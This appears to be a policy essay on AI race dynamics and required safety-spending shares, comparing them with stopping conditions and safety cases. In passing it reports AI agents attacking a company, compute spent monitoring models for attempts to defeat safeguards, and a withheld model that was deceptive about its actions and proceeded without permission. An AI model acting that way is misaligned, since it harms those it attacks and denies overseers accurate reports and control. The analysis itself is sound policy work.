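The contest formula leaves out the risk that the winner builds something dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds this risk to a model of several teams. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

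Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, and nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point becomes one point likelier to win. A win is worth s, the team's safety level, which is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. The team therefore gains s times one point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point likelier to end in disaster, so it also loses half a point. Cutting safety benefits the team as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams end up at s = 0.5, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

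Both teams would do better under a rule that bound them. If each had to set s at 0.9, each would still win half the time, but the chance of disaster would drop from 50 to 10 percent, and each team's chance of winning safely would rise from 25 to 45 percent. Without enforcement, though, either team could gain by cutting its safety again. This supports a common minimum, but a budget rule controls only what a team spends, while s is the safety it achieves.

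The model also implies that publishing audits of every company's research compute could make a voluntary arrangement more dangerous. If both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Publication should do less harm under an enforced minimum, since nobody could respond by going below it.

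*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same model to a different kind of share. Under a windfall clause, the winner gives away part of any enormous profits, so losing hurts less and the teams have less reason to cut safety. If the leading team is 0.4 ahead of its rival, enmity is 1, and everyone knows this, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it also had to give half its winnings to causes that the companies valued at 60 percent of their own success, it would choose 0.64. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company makes the sacrifice alone. A spending share could include the same condition.

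Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tested safety shares directly. His model has three companies that divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Faster progress raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but the company that arrives first is likelier to win a commercial prize. He then required every company to spend a given share on safety:

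| Required safety share | Compute each company then puts into capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 percent | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25 percent | 75.0% | 53.6% |

The companies speed up because safety research has already removed some of the danger, so each month of delay prevents less harm than before. Safety research also has diminishing returns in the model, where five times the safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast.

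The model probably exaggerates the speedup. Companies that put 25 percent into safety and 75 percent into research have nothing left for customers. A real company would run out of money, but this doesn't hurt companies in the model because Gan leaves service revenue out of their objectives. Even with this assumption, the required safety share lowers risk by 21 points.

Gan also finds that a common limit on speed cuts the risk much further, to about 6 percent. But that limit leaves almost no compute for capability research and extends the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. If the companies will accept at most a year's delay, the best common limit gives a risk of 47 percent, not far below the 53.6 percent from a large safety share. The starting risk of 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement, so the comparisons are more useful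 than the individual percentages.

There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round. Companies may behave differently because they have lawyers, boards and reputations that experimental participants lack. Still, a company is probably most likely to cut or abandon a voluntary share when it starts to lose.

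*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, a developer that is alone in setting aside a safety share loses less than the contest formula implies. But the argument would be a weak basis for a voluntary rule, because developers would have to believe it.

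### How far the genome comparison goes

AI developers spend private money, whereas Congress paid for the genome project. If Celera had won outright, NIH would have lost prestige and perhaps some of its budget, but it had no investors to repay. An AI developer that falls behind may lose customers and then the money to train its next model. NIH's spending was also on the public record, unlike OpenAI's use of its compute.

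NHGRI's project funding rose by 80 percent in the three years to 2001. Ethics grants took less than $7 million of the $137 million increase, and no scientific grants had to be cut to fund them. AI developers are also growing fast, so a safety team could expand without other teams shrinking. But if rivals grow equally fast, growth does not reduce the competitive disadvantage of setting aside a fixed share, because the contest formula depends only on the ratio of spending. Growth also does not fully explain why the share survived, since the Department of Energy kept to about 3 percent with a nearly flat budget.

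The department also had no legal minimum, so a law may be unnecessary when a promise is small and outsiders can check it. OpenAI's promise was larger and harder to check, and OpenAI did not keep it. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a promise's size from the effect of how easily outsiders can check it, but both probably matter.

The most serious difference is that ethics grants never delayed sequencing, while a safety team may find a reason to stop a training run. The genome project did face one ethical limit that would have slowed it down, and how it handled that limit is the most relevant part of its history for AI safety, and a discouraging one. Its consent form led donors to expect that no more than 10 percent of the sequence would come from any one of them. The project went far past that limit while keeping its ethics budget intact.

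### A share of what?

Revenue is the easiest base to check, especially for a company that publishes audited accounts. But if a developer earns $20 billion a year and spends $30 billion on research, with investors covering the gap, 5 percent of its revenue is only $1 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for 5 percent of its research spending. A new company with no revenue would owe nothing, even if it was training a dangerous model.

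A fixed share of research spending fits the purpose better, though the company decides which costs to call research. A share of compute is easier to verify, because records show what ran on the chips and for how long. It also reserves the resource that safety researchers are most likely to lack. But it does little for work that needs people more than chips, such as investigating an incident or reviewing whether a test is any good.

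A rule based on staff would cover that work, but a company could satisfy it by changing job titles. It could also hire researchers and leave them short of compute, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. The best rule would probably set a fixed share of compute, with a smaller requirement for senior staff.

### What counts, and who checks

OpenAI's recent monitoring shows how hard it is to define safety work. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads.

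Say a developer has 100 chips, and 40 of them run models that need monitoring. At OpenAI's rate, the monitoring takes another 8 chips, which is enough to meet a 5 percent safety quota without any safety research. Monitoring is real safety work, so excluding it from the quota would be odd. But the company needed it anyway to keep using its models, so the quota would not have changed what the company did.

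Some training is similarly hard to classify as safety or product work. OpenAI trains its models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and a model that admits it did not finish a task is both safer and a better product. The strict counting rules of Anthropic and of Dean and Larsen make relabelling harder, but they could push a company toward research that is easy to classify and away from possibly more useful safety work built into its main training runs.

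A regulator could count safety spending strictly and have developers report monitoring separately, so that outsiders could see both numbers. This would be better than counting only spending above the previous year's level, which would give companies no credit for existing work and so punish developers that had already spent a lot on safety and reward those that had neglected it.

Auditors would also have trouble verifying a small share. The 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach, if it is a share of all compute, is larger than a 5 percent quota, so an auditor could not tell whether a company had met the quota or spent nothing. An auditor could easily detect whether a company had reserved a third, but companies would have more reason to evade a requirement that large. NIH avoided this problem by giving each grant to a named researcher at another institution. An AI rule could similarly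 require that part of the money go outside the company.

### Who does the work

A large quota also requires enough good projects to fund, and NHGRI probably fell slightly short of its share in 1999 because it had too few. If Anthropic had to raise safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent, the level in July 2026, to a third, safety research would need to use more than five times as much. Safety researchers could use more chips, but few organisations can expand fivefold in a year without funding some weak work.

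AI may ease the shortage. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and a company can add automated experiments much faster than it can hire scientists. People still have to decide which experiments to run and whether to trust the results, particularly if the model doing the safety research might be misaligned.

A waiver like NIH's, which applied when there were too few fundable proposals, would give an AI company a reason to find fault with proposals during a race. A better rule would let the company carry unused compute from the fixed share forward for a year or two, then require it to give the remainder to outside researchers.

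A developer would also have to decide who controls the reserved compute. Peer review gave NIH's grantees some protection from officials, but the Superalignment team had no such protection from OpenAI's leaders. If the head of safety could use the reserved compute without asking the head of research, it would at least be available for safety work. Outsiders would be more independent, but much of the important work requires examining unreleased models, which companies are reluctant to let outsiders do.

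### Minimums, maximums and changing shares

Organizations can easily come to treat a required minimum as a maximum. NHGRI's spending stayed very close to 5 percent throughout the race, though the law allowed more. Once officials had complied, they had no reason to spend more. A 5 percent rule might similarly encourage an AI developer that spends 10 percent to cut back, since it could still tell the public that it met the standard.

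A range like Norway's would make this worse. A minimum that rises with a model's abilities would be better, though someone would have to measure those abilities. Dean and Larsen's proposal to cap capability research avoids the problem, because a company gains nothing by labelling extra work as safety once it has reached the cap. The cap is better for limiting a race but worse for ensuring that somebody does long-term safety research, since a company could comply without paying for any.

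### How much spending is justified?

None of this shows what percentage would be right. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) treats the question the way economists treat other risks to life. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

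His model asks how much of its income a society should give up now to reduce a single risk of extinction in the future. The main case makes these assumptions:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now if nobody spends anything to prevent it.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The average person's remaining life is worth 180 years of average consumption, and future generations count for nothing.

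On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best level falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, or to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Giving some weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises it to 29.5 percent.

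Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing makes sense when the risk is tiny or when money does little to reduce it. For example, the best amount is zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent and everything else is as in the main case.

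The value of life is the best-supported input in Jones's model. The effect of spending is much less certain, because there is no record of spending that measurably reduced the risk of extinction from AI. Jones tests a wide range of values for this effect, but the results still depend on the range he chose. The model also does not identify what the money should be spent on. It supports the view that large spending can make sense even if the risk is not close to certain, but it can't reliably determine the exact percentage to spend.

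Jones's minimum is also a share of the whole economy, not of a developer's budget. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts one percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. If a developer spent $30 billion a year on research and gave a third of it to safety, it would take 31 such companies to reach $310 billion. So even the most ambitious share proposed for AI companies would probably fall well short of Jones's minimum, and governments would have to supply most of the rest.

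Companies will also tend to spend too little by this standard, because they pay for the safety work while everyone benefits. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs and use the revenue for safety research. A uniform tax would leave the rivals' odds unchanged, much like a common share. Companies could not avoid it by relabeling projects as safety work, because someone else would spend the money. But outside researchers would still need access to the models, and developers in countries without the tax would gain an advantage.

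### A share compared with a condition that can stop work

Unlike a fixed share, which sets what a company spends regardless of what the research finds, a stopping condition sets what the company must show before it may continue, however much that costs. The usual document for this is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

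On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed safeguards that could support a safety case for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures to train the model to behave, contain it if it does not, and monitor it throughout. Developers would check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. A live monitoring system could automatically pause a run and alert staff. The guidelines do not cover a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

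OpenAI had already stopped some work by then. In August it halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Under its new monitoring rules, staff have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

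A condition like this can also raise safety spending without a quota. OpenAI spent heavily on monitoring because it had decided that some models could not run without it. If a developer needs evidence before it can proceed, its managers have a reason to give the safety team enough compute to produce that evidence. The head of research would then want the safety team to succeed, whereas under a fixed share the two compete for chips.

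A pause sets a company back by a less predictable amount than a fixed share does, but not necessarily by more. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning against a given rival by about 1.08. A six-week delay would therefore cut a company's chance against one equal rival from 50 to about 47 percent, roughly the same as if it reserved 10 percent of its compute and the rival reserved none, at r = 1. Gan chose the 1.08 figure to reproduce an assumed speed of racing, so this comparison, too, is an illustration. A pause with no end date could set a company back much further, and companies may fear that more than a budget they can plan for.

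The weakest part of a stopping condition is the person who decides whether the company has met it. OpenAI says that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group, and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The hospital board that ruled on the genome donor's DNA in 1998 accepted the argument that delay would be harmful. Company reviewers would hear similar arguments from colleagues whose work depended on the reviewers' decision.

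OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that internal tests can still stop a product. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company could easily skip a version. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted and only the safety team distrusted.

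Conditions also require a way to tell when they apply. In late November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they favour using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI publishes. A company could dispute whether it had reached a threshold, just as it could dispute what counts as safety spending.

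### What each side can still say

Critics of a fixed share can argue that a good stopping condition makes it unnecessary. They can say that the decision to go ahead should depend on how strong the evidence is, not on whether the company spent 2 percent or 30 percent to get it.

Supporters of a fixed share reply, with good reason, that the methods for producing such evidence do not fully exist. OpenAI accepts this when it calls safety cases aspirational. A team preparing the next release will pay for tests of that release, but it has little reason to fund five years of work on controlling systems much smarter than people. A reserved share could protect that long-term research, as NIH's reserved share protected ethics proposals that would otherwise have lost to sequencing.

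Critics can reply that a fixed share protects the safety department but not the public. An AI developer could fund excellent safety researchers and overrule them every time. It might even benefit from funding them, because the spending would reassure customers and legislators. Supporters have to add some right for the researchers to publish their findings or take them to someone who can stop the work, because a higher percentage would not keep the developer from overruling them.

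Supporters of a fixed share can say that a common rule puts each company at very little disadvantage to its rivals, and that some developers now ask for common rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory safety regulation based on capabilities. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that a cautious company does not fall behind a careless one. But OpenAI asked for safety requirements, not a spending quota, so its support for regulation does not show that it would accept one.

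Companies could try to agree on a share among themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. But competitors that jointly limit their research may violate competition law. Gan notes that American guidance calls for judging joint standards case by case, and thinks safety rules differ from agreements on prices or output. A law setting the share would remove most of that uncertainty for American companies and bind those that refused to join an agreement, though it still wouldn't cover developers abroad.
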